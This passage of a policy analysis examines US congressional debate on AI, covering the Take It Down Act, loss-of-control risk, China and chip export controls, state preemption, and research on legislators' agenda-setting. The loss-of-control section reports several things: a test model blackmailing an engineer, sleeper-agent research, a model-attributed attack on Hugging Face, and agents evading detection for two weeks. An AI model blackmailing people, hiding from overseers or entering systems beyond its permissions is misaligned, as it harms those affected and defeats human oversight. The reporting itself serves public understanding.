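This suggests that a narrow remedy matters most, partly because it keeps the opposition weak. There is some support for that in the data center debate, where the House passed a bill on data centers' energy costs in September but the proposal to halt construction did not advance.

But a narrow bill with sympathetic victims can still fail. The DEFIANCE Act would have let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people responsible. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in July 2024, but the House didn't vote on it before that Congress ended. By 2025, the Take It Down Act had other advantages, because Cruz had become a committee chairman and the president and first lady wanted the bill. Three or four bills are too few to show how much each advantage helped.

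Publicity probably mattered in a more limited way. Objecting to unanimous consent for the Take It Down Act would have been embarrassing after two teenagers had told their stories on television. That pressure works best when people can see exactly what an objection would prevent. A senator who opposes a construction ban is harder to embarrass because he can say he is protecting jobs.

### What easy bills may leave undone

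People who worry more about catastrophe can reply that if Congress passes only narrow, popular bills, its members can tell voters they have acted on AI while the most dangerous systems remain largely unregulated. Sanders made much the same complaint in his 2026 post, months after the Take It Down Act became law, when he said Congress had not seriously discussed AI's existential threat.

There is little sign that the Take It Down Act displaced other AI legislation, though the worry is reasonable. The act passed the Senate without a roll call and took very little floor time. It is also unclear whether Congress would have regulated frontier models if it had ignored deepfakes, since opponents of frontier rules had their own reasons. The fight over children's bills has used much more committee time and may be doing more to hold back other AI legislation.

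A better example of the danger is a deal that the White House offered Congress in June 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, reports that the administration would support the Kids Online Safety Act, federal age verification and the NO FAKES Act, which would protect people from unauthorized AI copies of their voice or likeness. In return, Congress would block state AI laws. If Congress wrote the preemption broadly enough, parents could get a federal law on children's apps but lose state rules on catastrophic risk, such as California's SB-53.

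## The main points of disagreement and the evidence on each

Members of Congress who argue over an AI bill usually disagree on at least one of three questions: whether people could lose control of an AI system, whether rules for American companies would help China, and whether federal law should override state laws. Evidence can partly answer the first two, but the third depends more on what Congress would put in place of the state laws.

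### Is loss of control a credible danger?

Supporters of strict rules say developers are already failing to control their models and the failures will get worse as the models improve. Skeptics say these failures are ordinary security lapses that companies exaggerate.

Members discussed the danger at some length in June 2025, at a hearing of the House select committee on China. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes much of it. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about a test scenario in which Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail an engineer, and about research on "sleeper agents", models that can behave normally for months before a hidden behavior starts. Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, said that safety testing might reduce such risks. "I'm not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn told him. Nathaniel Moran, who later co-wrote the AI Kill Switch Act, said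 AI systems would soon be able to do their own research and development.

Dunn's examples came from experiments designed to test whether a model could behave badly, so they don't show how often a model would do so in ordinary use. The incidents of 2026 are stronger evidence because they involved real computers belonging to other people. One was the attack on Hugging Face, which Settra (2026) attributes to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

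These incidents show that several leading developers have failed to contain their models, but not that a model kept running after its developer tried to stop it. To do that, a model would need access to computers its developer didn't control, and would have to keep that access while people were looking for it. OpenAI's agents went unnoticed for nearly two weeks, which suggests that avoiding detection is easier than skeptics assumed.

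AI researchers disagree about the danger, so legislators on either side can find an expert to quote. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic fears human extinction within a decade, while Yann LeCun, one of the field's best-known scientists, thinks companies are stoking fear. Their views rest largely on judgments about systems nobody has built yet.

### Do companies warn in order to win favorable rules?

LeCun made that charge on X in November 2025, in an exchange with Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat. Anthropic had just reported that hackers, probably sponsored by the Chinese state, had used its Claude Code tool against technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and four intrusions succeeded, according to Transformer's *Silicon Valley should put the mask back on*.

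Murphy wrote "Guys wake the f up" and said AI would "destroy us—sooner than we think" unless regulating it became a national priority "tomorrow". LeCun, who was then at Meta, answered that companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to frighten people into stricter rules. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* describes his main concern as open models, which anyone can download and run. He thought the companies wanted to shut these models out of the market.

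Some security researchers also doubted Anthropic's account. Common Dreams reported that Dan Tentler of the Phobos Group refused to believe that attackers could get models "to jump through hoops that nobody else can". This doubt was reasonable in 2025, when outsiders had to rely largely on Anthropic's description of the attack. It is much weaker now that models have entered outside systems without a hacker directing them.

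Murphy's post also went further than the evidence in predicting that AI would destroy everyone. People started the campaign and chose its targets, so it was misuse of a model rather than loss of control, and Anthropic disrupted it. The attack was still a good reason to regulate AI.

A month before LeCun made his charge, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had made a similar one, accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the accusation, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

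Anthropic does have a commercial interest in this debate. It sells access to models that it keeps on its own computers, so a law that drove free models off the market would remove some cheap competitors. Meta had the opposite interest because it had released its main models openly. Since there are interests on both sides, it is more useful to look at whom the proposed rules would burden.

By that test, the charge fits the later bills in Congress rather badly. The FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties would fall on the biggest spenders, and the Lieu–Moran bill could place lighter requirements on open models than on Anthropic's. LeCun could make a better case against the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which would require every developer above its computing threshold to join a testing program.

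Safety is also a reason to treat open models differently. Anthropic could disrupt the hackers' campaign because it ran the model they used. Nobody can cut off a hacker who runs his own copy of an open model, and Transformer noted that open models would eventually be capable of such attacks. A rule that burdens open models might therefore be a sensible precaution even if it also helps Anthropic.

Amodei's later request would burden his own company more. In September 2026 he called for a slowdown across the leading AI companies (PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls* (2026)), which would delay Anthropic's products along with everyone else's. The slowdown might also protect the leading companies from newcomers, depending on who had to slow down.

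Murphy wanted urgent action, but more than a year after his post, Congress had not passed a law on how companies build frontier models.

A developer's failed attempt to shut down a model would end most of this argument, but by then it might be too late for a law to help. Better records of smaller incidents would be more useful. An independent investigator with a company's full logs could establish whether a model hid what it was doing, how quickly anyone noticed, and whether it stopped when told to. Over several years, Congress could see whether such incidents became more common as models improved. The companies hold most of this information and largely decide what to publish, so mandatory incident reports would help. Skeptics who suspect companies of exaggerating have as much reason to want these reports as Sanders does.

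### Does regulation cost the lead over China?

House Speaker Mike Johnson and Ted Cruz warn that restraint would let China overtake the United States. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, says the country can make AI safer and keep its lead.

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI policy official, told the June 2025 hearing that both sides were treating two separate races as one. In testimony published by the U.S. House of Representatives, he described a familiar contest with China for commercial and military advantage, and a race toward superintelligence that "cannot be won – only survived". He wanted "deregulation and acceleration" in the first. For the second, he proposed narrow talks with Beijing and perhaps a treaty, if each country could verify that the other was keeping it.

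Beall distinguishes the race to sell AI from the race to build superintelligence, so a member can want to beat China in the first and still want an agreement with China on the second. But the same companies are in both races, often with the same models. A company that builds a better programming model to win customers also gets a better tool for building its next model. Deregulating the commercial race would therefore also speed up the race to superintelligence, which Beall thinks nobody can win. His testimony didn't explain how to avoid this.

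Some committee members did not accept that the second race was unwinnable. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, said the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted something like the Geneva Conventions to limit the most extreme uses of AI.

Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, asked whether safety came at the expense of speed. Clark answered that airbags and seat belts had helped sell cars and safer AI would sell better too. Thomas Mahnken, a defense analyst, told Johnson that too much emphasis on safety could slow the country down and that China was not having a similar conversation.

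Warner made an argument like Clark's in a July 2026 floor speech (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda*, 2026). He said that leading the world meant building "the most trusted models" as well as the most powerful ones. He argued that electricity, cars and airplanes had all succeeded because rules gave people the confidence to use them. His Secure AI Development Act would require testing of the most advanced models and set up a voluntary system for reporting incidents, modeled on aviation. He returned to the subject in a September interview (PBS News, *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety*, 2026).

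The argument from trust is persuasive for harms that customers notice. A bank won't buy an agent that loses its money. But if somebody else's agent breaks into a hospital's network, the hospital can't take its business elsewhere, because it isn't the developer's customer. Pressure from customers alone won't make companies prevent that kind of harm, which is presumably one reason Warner wants the testing to be mandatory.

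His argument about security is stronger. He warned in the speech that adversaries could steal frontier models and use them against the United States. A company loses the lead if Chinese hackers steal a model it spent a year building, so a rule that makes theft harder protects the lead even if it delays a release.

On September 24, Warner and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii introduced another bill that would require testing before release. Warner planned to seek unanimous consent for it that afternoon, but told reporters that it "probably won't happen" (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*).

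### How large the lead is and what a rule would cost

Both sides use the small American lead as evidence. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. He concludes that the United States would permanently give up safety for an advantage that lasts only months. Cruz could use the same figures to argue that the country has no time to spare.

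The figures are from early 2025, and a gap in test scores doesn't translate directly into time. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones. Suppose for illustration that the lead is six months and that both countries are advancing at the same speed. Different rules would then have very different effects:

- A test that holds back each release by one month would cut the lead in released products to five months. It would stay there, because developers can work on the next model while they wait.
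- A rule that makes research itself 10 percent slower would cost a little over a month each year and use up the lead in five years.
- A one-year pause that China did not join would put China six months ahead.

So Johnson's warning applies much more to the Sanders–Casar pause than to a month of testing. These figures also assume that Chinese developers would progress just as fast if the Americans slowed down. At the hearing, Mahnken described China as a fast follower, which suggests they might not. Zvi points out that a fast follower will also follow a faster leader, so hurrying may not widen the American lead. To the extent that Chinese companies learn from American releases, slowing the Americans would slow them too.

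Abiri also argues that good regulation often helps innovation, but his evidence is less direct because, as he acknowledges, much of the research concerns environmental rules. One review he cites found that those rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. That finding may not apply to AI, because a factory that installs a filter isn't usually in a race where a few months matter.

California's SB-53 provides a more direct test. The law, which requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, took effect in January 2026, and American companies still lead in AI. This suggests that disclosure rules do little to hurt competitiveness, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of a requirement like Cantwell's audit before release.

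China also regulates AI. Since August 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. Chinese developers narrowed the gap while working under some of these rules, so regulation does not necessarily prevent a country from catching up. But the rules are mostly meant to control what people read and see, so they don't show that Beijing would hold back a powerful model for fear of losing control of it. Mahnken may be right to doubt that it would.

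The most useful new evidence would come from a temporary testing law. Officials could record how long testing delayed each model and compare the US lead over China before and after the law took effect. The Hawley–Blumenthal program is set to end after seven years, but that is a long trial when the lead is only months.

### Chip export controls divide members differently

Legislators' views on AI safety rules are a poor predictor of their views on chip exports. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing in June 2026, chairman Tim Scott, a South Carolina Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, both worried about China gaining ground in AI. David Feith, a former National Security Council official, urged Congress to pass three export bills, adding "kudos on the bipartisanship" (IANS's *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (2026)). Several Republicans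 at the hearing warned that restricting American companies too aggressively could help their Chinese competitors.

| Bill | What it would do | Leading sponsors |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months | Jim Banks (R-Ind.), Brian Mast (R-Fla.) |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking on advanced chips and make exporters report diversion or tampering | Tom Cotton (R-Ark.) |
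| MATCH Act | Press allied countries to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment, and apply American controls to their companies if they refuse | Pete Ricketts (R-Neb.), Chuck Schumer (D-N.Y.), Jim Risch (R-Idaho), Andy Kim (D-N.J.) |

These bills restrict American companies in order to slow China, which appeals to Republicans who care most about the race and to Democrats who also want safety rules at home. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of Cotton's bill 42–0 in March 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). No proposal to block the release of unsafe models has received a comparable vote.

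Members who vote for these bills have accepted that some regulation of American companies can help the country stay ahead. They can still oppose safety rules, but they need a more specific reason than harm to American business.

The main opponents of the controls are chip companies, their industry groups and people in the administration. Industry groups told congressional leaders in September that Cotton's bill would reinforce the idea that customers can't trust American products. Unlike those groups, Anthropic supported the controls. It has a commercial reason to do so as well as a safety one, because it doesn't sell chips and competes with Chinese AI companies. In January, Sacks endorsed a post claiming that the AI Overwatch Act would limit Trump's ability to position the country against China (Roll Call (2026)). Mast replied that his bill supported what Trump was already doing.

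The best case for selling some chips is that China can't buy the most advanced ones and that its companies will stay dependent on American technology. Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) contrasts this argument with a fact sheet that an advocacy group gave to Republicans, which noted that China had admitted it can't beat the United States in AI without better chips. If better chips are what China most needs, the United States gives up a lot by selling them to keep China dependent. Clark told the 2025 hearing that China was several years from matching the leading makers of chips and chipmaking equipment. That gives export controls time to work, though they may also lead China to try harder to build its own industry.

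The two sides also disagree about who uses the chips. Mast's committee called them "the cutting edge of warfare" and named Alibaba and Tencent as Chinese military companies (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act*, 2026). Nvidia says the Chinese military has not bought its chips. Both claims could be true if a company buys chips for its own business and later does work for the military. Location tracking would show only where a chip is, not how its owner uses it.

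Export controls may also make an agreement with China harder. The Chinese government said that these and similar measures would severely disrupt world trade. Before Trump and Xi met in September, PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reported that each government saw the other as the problem. A legislator who follows Beall's advice to both protect American technology and talk to Beijing would have to manage the conflict between those aims.

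By December 9, 2026, all three bills were in the House's final version of the annual defense bill, and Congress was on track to pass it within days. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) attributes their progress to bipartisan anger at Nvidia's chief executive, who had been questioned at a hearing the week before about whether he knowingly helped chips reach China. Scott approved the bills for inclusion before leading that hearing. In 2025, Nvidia and the White House got a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed from the defense bill. The hearing probably helped, but Senate Republicans had agreed by September to attach the Cotton and Ricketts bills to their version.

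### Should Congress override state laws?

The best argument for preemption is that a company trains a frontier model once and sells it nationwide, so the strictest large state can in effect set the rules for people who never elected its legislators. The federal government is also better placed to judge some of the dangers, because a state agency can't ask the intelligence services what a foreign government is doing with stolen models. Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, warned the June 2025 hearing about a "patchwork" of state laws, and that autumn Sacks said a "state regulatory frenzy" was damaging startups.

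The best argument against blocking state AI laws is that states have passed laws on frontier models and Congress has not. Clark told LaHood that he wanted a federal framework, but that blocking state laws before one existed would leave a vacuum just as powerful AI was arriving. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB-53, complained after the November 2025 cyberattack that most of the industry still wanted a federal ban on state AI rules "with no federal substitute". States can also try different approaches before Congress chooses one, and a mistake in one state's law does less damage than one in a national law.

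Supporters of preemption often cite the number of state bills, such as the nearly 100 on chatbot safety that Ambrose counted. But most bills never become law, so counting them overstates the problem. Many of those that do pass, including laws to protect children, would remain in force under the FRONTIER Act.

The most prominent state laws on frontier models are California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, and a company can comply with both. For example, California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident and New York gives it 72 hours, so a developer that reports to both states within 72 hours meets both deadlines. Filing two reports is a nuisance, but a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on computing can afford the lawyers. State laws would truly conflict if one required something that another prohibited.

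The patchwork argument is stronger for a small company that sells, say, hiring software in thirty states and has to follow different rules in each. But the FRONTIER Act would mostly leave those rules in place, and the laws it would override apply mainly to companies that can afford to comply. The Senate draft's broader override might help the small company more, but it would also remove more protections.

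Congress could settle the factual part of this dispute fairly easily by asking companies which state laws they can't obey at the same time and what it costs them to comply with the rest. Evidence can't settle whether Californians should be able to demand more safety than Congress does. Senators who voted against the 2025 state-law moratorium could still disagree about that, because the moratorium would have put so little in place of the state rules.

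If state laws stayed in force until the federal duties began, overriding them would not create the regulatory vacuum Clark describes. A member who mainly objects to fifty sets of rules, as Tim Sheehy does, could probably accept that delay.

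## Does public talk shape legislation? Two accounts and the research

Members of Congress have argued publicly about AI since 2023 without passing a law on how companies build frontier models. Political scientists disagreed about the purpose of legislators' talk long before AI, and they have two main accounts of it. One is that a statement can be worth making even if it leads to no legislation, and the other is that statements help determine which bills are considered.

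### Talk as position-taking

David Mayhew, a political scientist at Yale, set out the more skeptical account in *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974). He asked how members of Congress would behave if they cared only about reelection, and concluded they would spend much of their time advertising themselves, claiming credit for benefits and taking positions. Voters and donors can reward a position as soon as they hear it, but they can rarely tell whether a particular member made a bill pass or fail. A member therefore gains from stating a position they like, whether or not it affects legislation.

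AI policy fits this account well. A senator can warn of human extinction and have the clip online within the hour, but will get little notice for spending a month improving the definition of "recursive self-improvement." Legislators also find it hard to claim credit for preventing a catastrophe, because the people a law saved would never know it. Ted Cruz could claim credit more easily for the Take It Down Act, since two teenagers who had been victims of deepfakes could stand beside him at the press conference.

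A member can be sincerely frightened of AI and still find that voters reward speeches about it much more than months of work on a bill.

Legislators can also take positions through formal procedure. A bill may do little more than state a position, and hearings offer a similar opportunity. The political scientist Ju Yeon Park scored members' remarks in thousands of House hearings from 1997 to 2016, separating attempts to send a political message, which she calls grandstanding, from attempts to get information. Members grandstanded more when they had less power over legislation, for example when they were in the minority and the other party also held the White House. In later work, she found that House members who grandstanded more tended to do better at the next election.

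Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar, Chris Murphy and Ed Markey were all in that position in 2025 and 2026, so Park's findings would lead us to expect many speeches from them whatever they hoped to achieve. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. If these legislators talked about AI mostly because they lacked power, we would expect them to replace some of that talk with hearings and markups then.

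### Talk as agenda-setting

John Kingdon gave a more hopeful account in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after roughly 250 interviews with people who worked on health and transportation policy in Washington. He described three things that develop largely separately: the problems people worry about, the proposals specialists work on, and political conditions such as the national mood and who holds office. A major change in the law becomes likely when all three come together, which Kingdon called a policy window. An accident or an election can open a window, and it may close within months.

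Few people can write a good bill and win support for it in that time. The advantage goes to those who have already done the work, which includes years of repeating an idea until it no longer sounds strange. Talk could help a bill in several ways:

- It can set the agenda. Committee chairs are more likely to schedule a bill on a subject that people are discussing.
- It can find allies, because a public statement tells other offices whom to call. Casar, for example, hopes that his call to ban recursive self-improvement will attract Republicans.
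- It can commit the speaker. A senator who has demanded mandatory testing on television will find it awkward to vote against it.
- It can prepare a bill for the right moment. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had a testing bill ready almost a year before the warnings of September 2026.

Commitment is probably the weakest of these. Cruz went from mocking fears of AI catastrophe to negotiating a bill about them, apparently with few consequences for himself.

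*Looking through a policy window* applies Kingdon's ideas to the federal AI agenda. It found that advocates of AI ethics had "remarkable success" in drawing attention to social and ethical questions. They had only partial success in changing policy, because the government added these concerns to an older strategy built around economic growth and international competition. So talk can put a subject on the agenda without changing the government's main goals.

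The two accounts often explain the same act equally well. Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act had almost no chance of passing in the Congress where they introduced it. On Mayhew's account, the sponsors had already got what they needed by announcing the bill, while on Kingdon's account, they were making a narrower ban sound reasonable for later. Both accounts are also hard to disprove. If a bill fails, a follower of Kingdon can say the policy window has not opened yet, and if it passes, a follower of Mayhew can say the sponsors wanted the credit.

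### Who leads whom

If talk sets agendas, it matters whether legislators start public conversations or join them. Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019), in *Who Leads?*, studied this with 651,116 tweets that members of Congress sent in 2013 and 2014. They used software to sort the tweets into topics by their wording and kept 46 political issues, such as gun violence and student debt. They then measured how much attention four groups of Twitter users paid to the same issues each day:

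- about 25,000 randomly chosen Americans
- 10,000 people who followed at least one major news outlet
- 10,000 Democratic supporters
- 10,000 Republican supporters

The researchers counted someone as a party's supporter if they followed at least three of its members of Congress and none from the other party. They also collected tweets from the 36 largest news outlets, because legislators and the public might both have been reacting to the news.

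They used a statistical model to test whether one group's attention to an issue predicts another group's attention over the following days, controlling for what every group had discussed in the previous week. Suppose Democratic supporters devote 10 percent of their attention to an issue for one day, having ignored it before. The model predicts that Democrats in Congress will give it a total of about 3 percentage points of extra attention over the next 15 days. If the supporters' interest lasts, the response is about 7 points. The same one-day jump among the general public predicts only about 2 points from Democrats in Congress and 1.5 from Republicans.

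Members of Congress influenced their supporters less than their supporters influenced them. When Republican members made such a jump, their supporters' attention rose by about 1.25 points, compared with about 3 points in the other direction. But members talk about politics much more than other people do, so large jumps in attention are more likely to come from them.

On average, then, members followed the public more than they led it, and they mostly followed committed people on their own side. This fits Mayhew's account, since members most need those people's approval in a primary. Similarly, *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from CSMaP, a social media research center at New York University, reports that state legislators respond to national politicians as well as to constituents, and most strongly to politically engaged partisans in their own states.

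But Barberá and colleagues call their analysis descriptive, and it can't rule out that some event they didn't measure drew both groups' attention to the same issue. It also measures only attention, so it doesn't show whether a member who tweets about guns after his supporters do goes on to write a bill. AI was not among the 46 issues, and voters may have had less to teach their representatives about a new and technical subject.

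Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, used similar methods on AI. He compared 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI to 1,477 tweets about AI from members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019. In a week when public tweeting was one standard deviation above normal, Congress sent about 22 percent more tweets on AI than usual. When Congress tweeted heavily, the public sent only 2.4 percent more. He also modeled whether one group's tweets came in the weeks before the other's, and again found that the public led.

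The 22 percent increase amounts to only about one and a half extra tweets a week from the whole of Congress. The effect was clear when people discussed AI as a source of innovation and economic growth, but it was not statistically significant when they discussed ethics or competition with China.

Even so, Congress became much more interested in both subjects. Ethics rose from almost none of its AI tweets to about half over the three years, and competition rose to about a quarter. Something other than the public conversation on Twitter probably caused the change, perhaps experts, advocacy groups or the news. People who tweet with #AI are a poor sample of voters, since many follow or work in the industry. The data also stop three years before ChatGPT's release, at a time when hardly anyone in Congress was discussing loss of control.

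Politicians' tweets are a reasonable guide to what they say elsewhere. Barberá and colleagues cite research showing that members' tweets and press releases cover much the same issues, and *Social Media and Political Agenda Setting* cites a similar result for politicians' tweets, media appearances and work in parliament.

### An experiment on state legislators

Unlike these studies, an experiment can change what legislators hear and measure how they respond. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank in late 2021 to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, randomly assigning each office one of six messages. Some messages told a story, some gave expert information with a fact sheet, and the control messages only described the think tank. Each type came in two versions, one emphasizing technological competition and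 the other ethics.

One of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. Another was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). All the emails invited legislators to a webinar about AI that December. The researchers recorded whether anyone in a legislator's office clicked a link, registered or attended.

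Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent over the control messages, and stories by 34 percent (30 percent in the researchers' 2024 article). The researchers treat the two approaches as equally effective, which is surprising for such a technical subject. The ethics messages did as well as the economic ones, regardless of the legislator's party. Offices in states that had not yet passed an AI law were more likely to respond, as were offices in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions.

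Because the researchers assigned the messages at random, they can attribute the difference to the content. The result supports the first step in Kingdon's account, that the right message can win a legislator's attention. It may also help explain why sponsors of children's bills bring grieving parents to hearings.

But clicking on a story is weak evidence of how a legislator will vote. The 34 percent is relative to the control group, so most offices may still have ignored the stories. A staff member, rather than the legislator, could also have clicked. A think tank sent the messages privately, so the experiment doesn't test whether a senator's speech has the same effect on other senators.

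Adam Zelizer came closer to testing effects on legislation. He told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that he worked for a caucus in a Southern state legislature and briefed about 75 legislators on real bills. He had prepared briefings on 16 bills, and he randomly varied what legislators learned to see whether their positions changed. According to the interview's introduction, lawmakers take cues from their best-informed colleagues and follow them when they change their minds. If so, a few well-informed members could have a large influence on AI bills. But Zelizer briefed legislators in private meetings, so his work is better evidence for the value of briefings than for the value of posts.

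### What members put in their bills

Bills show more commitment than posts, if only because they take more work to write. *When AI Meets AI*, an article by Heonuk Ha of the University of Michigan, examines 204 federal AI bills from 2021 to 2024. Members introduced 113 of them in the House and 91 in the Senate, and Democrats sponsored about 70 percent. Ha discussed the article in an interview with the political scientist Matt Grossmann (transcript in Grossmann (2025), *Making AI policy*).

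Ha used machine learning to sort the bills' summaries into five themes:

- technology and innovation
- government operations and content regulation
- research and education
- data governance
- health care and human services

He then scored each summary's tone by counting positive and negative words. House bills were more positive than Senate bills, and Democratic bills more positive than Republican ones. Democrats wrote more about education and public welfare, while Republicans wrote more about national security and risk.

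That seems to conflict with what members say. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, built a database of members' public statements and bills on AI. Its article *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* concludes that views now largely follow party lines, with Democrats generally wanting more guardrails and Republicans mostly favoring a hands-off approach. Both findings could be right, because Ha's bills end in 2024 and a positive tone doesn't mean light regulation. For example, a bill to "improve" and "protect" public services by restricting how agencies use AI might well score as positive.

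Ha acknowledges several limits. He used summaries of 50 to 100 words, which may leave out important provisions, and counting words misses context. The software also only grouped the words, so Ha had to decide what each theme meant. The larger limit for this section is that he didn't compare the bills with what their sponsors said in public. We therefore can't tell from his results whether talk produced the bills, or whether members introduced some of them mainly to have something to talk about.

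Grossmann's other guest, Chinnu Parinandi of the University of Colorado, studied 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022. Grossmann suggested to him that legislation seemed disconnected from public discussion of human extinction and mass unemployment. Parinandi agreed that legislators were treating AI as "a fairly normal policy problem", and thought the large companies' interest in profit was part of the reason. But his data end around the release of ChatGPT, and most of the catastrophic-risk bills came later.

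The NOTUS findings also suggest that talk can make a law less likely. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told the outlet that in his three years in Congress "a lot of that bipartisanship ground to a halt". Once a party's members have taken a public position, a compromise can look like a defeat. Mayhew's and Kingdon's accounts contain little about this, but it could matter a good deal in the Senate, where AI bills need votes from both parties. It is also hard to tell whether members' statements divided the parties or only reflected an existing division. *How new issues become polarized* examines how such divisions develop, using a survey of 129 state legislators and case studies of state AI laws.

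### Counting talk and counting laws

The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), has tracked both how often legislators mention AI and the laws they pass on it. *The AI Index 2021 Report* found more than three times as many mentions of AI in the congressional record for 2019–2020 as in the previous two years. The latest worldwide count is in the 2025 edition, whose *Policy and Governance* page says mentions in legislative proceedings keep rising. Longterm Wiki, which summarizes the report, gives the increase as 21.3 percent across 75 countries. The Stanford page also says members of Congress have proposed more AI bills while the number passed "remains low".

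The table adds more recent figures. The first two rows come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, and the others come from the *2025 State of State AI Policy* by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Witnesses at congressional hearings on AI | 5 in 2017, 18 in 2022 | 131 in 2023, 102 in 2025 |
| Federal AI laws | None by the end of 2016 | 25 by the end of 2025 |
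| AI bills introduced in the states | 634 in 2024 | 1,208 in 2025 |
| State AI laws enacted | 99 in 2024 | 144 in 2025 |

Ha counted 204 federal bills in four years, while the AI Index counts 25 federal laws in ten. This gap doesn't prove that the talk was idle, partly because the count of laws is too low. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) explains that the annual defense bill counts as one law, even though it collects many smaller measures that members first proposed separately. If ten AI bills died in committee and Congress then copied them all into the defense bill, the count would show ten failures and one success, although every sponsor got what they wanted. The distortion is serious because most successful federal AI lawmaking has gone through that bill.

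The counts also depend on the method. The 2025 edition counted 27 US AI laws through 2024, while the 2026 edition, which used a different database, counted only 25 through 2025. For state laws enacted in 2025, Stanford HAI counts 150 and MultiState counts 144.

States can pass more AI laws even when a smaller share of bills succeeds. They enacted about 16 percent of the AI bills introduced in 2024 and 12 percent in 2025, but the number of new laws rose by almost half. The number of bills can grow much faster than legislators' capacity to pass them. Many bills are also near-duplicates, so four sponsors with similar chatbot bills may need only one law.

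A speech in 2024 may contribute to a law in 2027, and a count that stops in 2025 would miss that law.

Some public talk is meant to prevent laws, so a count of new laws doesn't measure whether it succeeded. Mike Johnson says that AI companies can regulate themselves, so a year without new federal rules is a success for him. Legislators who oppose federal preemption of state AI laws succeed when a preemption provision fails, as one did in the 2025 vote.

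A smaller gap wouldn't prove that talk leads to laws, either, because both could rise for the same reason. The number of witnesses rose sevenfold between 2022 and 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, which also gave legislators a reason to write bills. Some of the bills also do very little. *Regulate, Promote, or Study?* (Langehennig and Roney, 2026) classified about 62 percent of state AI bills as regulatory, but found that one in four only set up task forces, studies or reports, which need not require anything of companies.

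### Four questions to ask of any case

Counts and averages can't show whether public talk influenced a particular law, so each law has to be examined separately. Four questions help with this, and the Take It Down Act is an example of how to apply them.

**Did the talk come before the change?** Public talk can't have influenced a vote that came before it. Melania Trump held her roundtable on deepfakes in March 2025, after the Senate had passed the bill twice, so it could have influenced the House vote in April but neither Senate vote. The sponsors' press conference with two victims in June 2024 came before all three votes.

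There is better evidence that a speech influenced a law when the law contains something specific the speaker asked for. A general warning that AI is dangerous is weaker evidence, because it could precede almost any AI bill. The act's 48-hour deadline for removing images matches the complaint of one of the girls at the press conference, whose pictures had stayed online for months. When members speak against a provision, the equivalent evidence is that negotiators took it out.

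Factors other than public debate could explain why the Take It Down Act passed. By 2025, large platforms, the president and a committee chairman supported it. Any of these might have been enough to get a narrow bill passed when few members wanted to oppose it. Elections, court rulings, lobbying and accidents can also lead to laws that legislators later credit to their own speeches.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the public talk, but comparing the Take It Down Act with a similar bill can help. In 2024 the House let both bills on sexual deepfakes die, the Take It Down Act and the DEFIANCE Act, so publicity and sympathetic victims had not been enough to get either through the House. In 2025 the House passed the Take It Down Act within two months of the first lady's roundtable. The bill might have waited there another year without her and the president, though she might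 have had no bill to support if the girls and the sponsors had not campaigned earlier.

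## The Senate forums of 2023 and the 2025 vote on state AI laws

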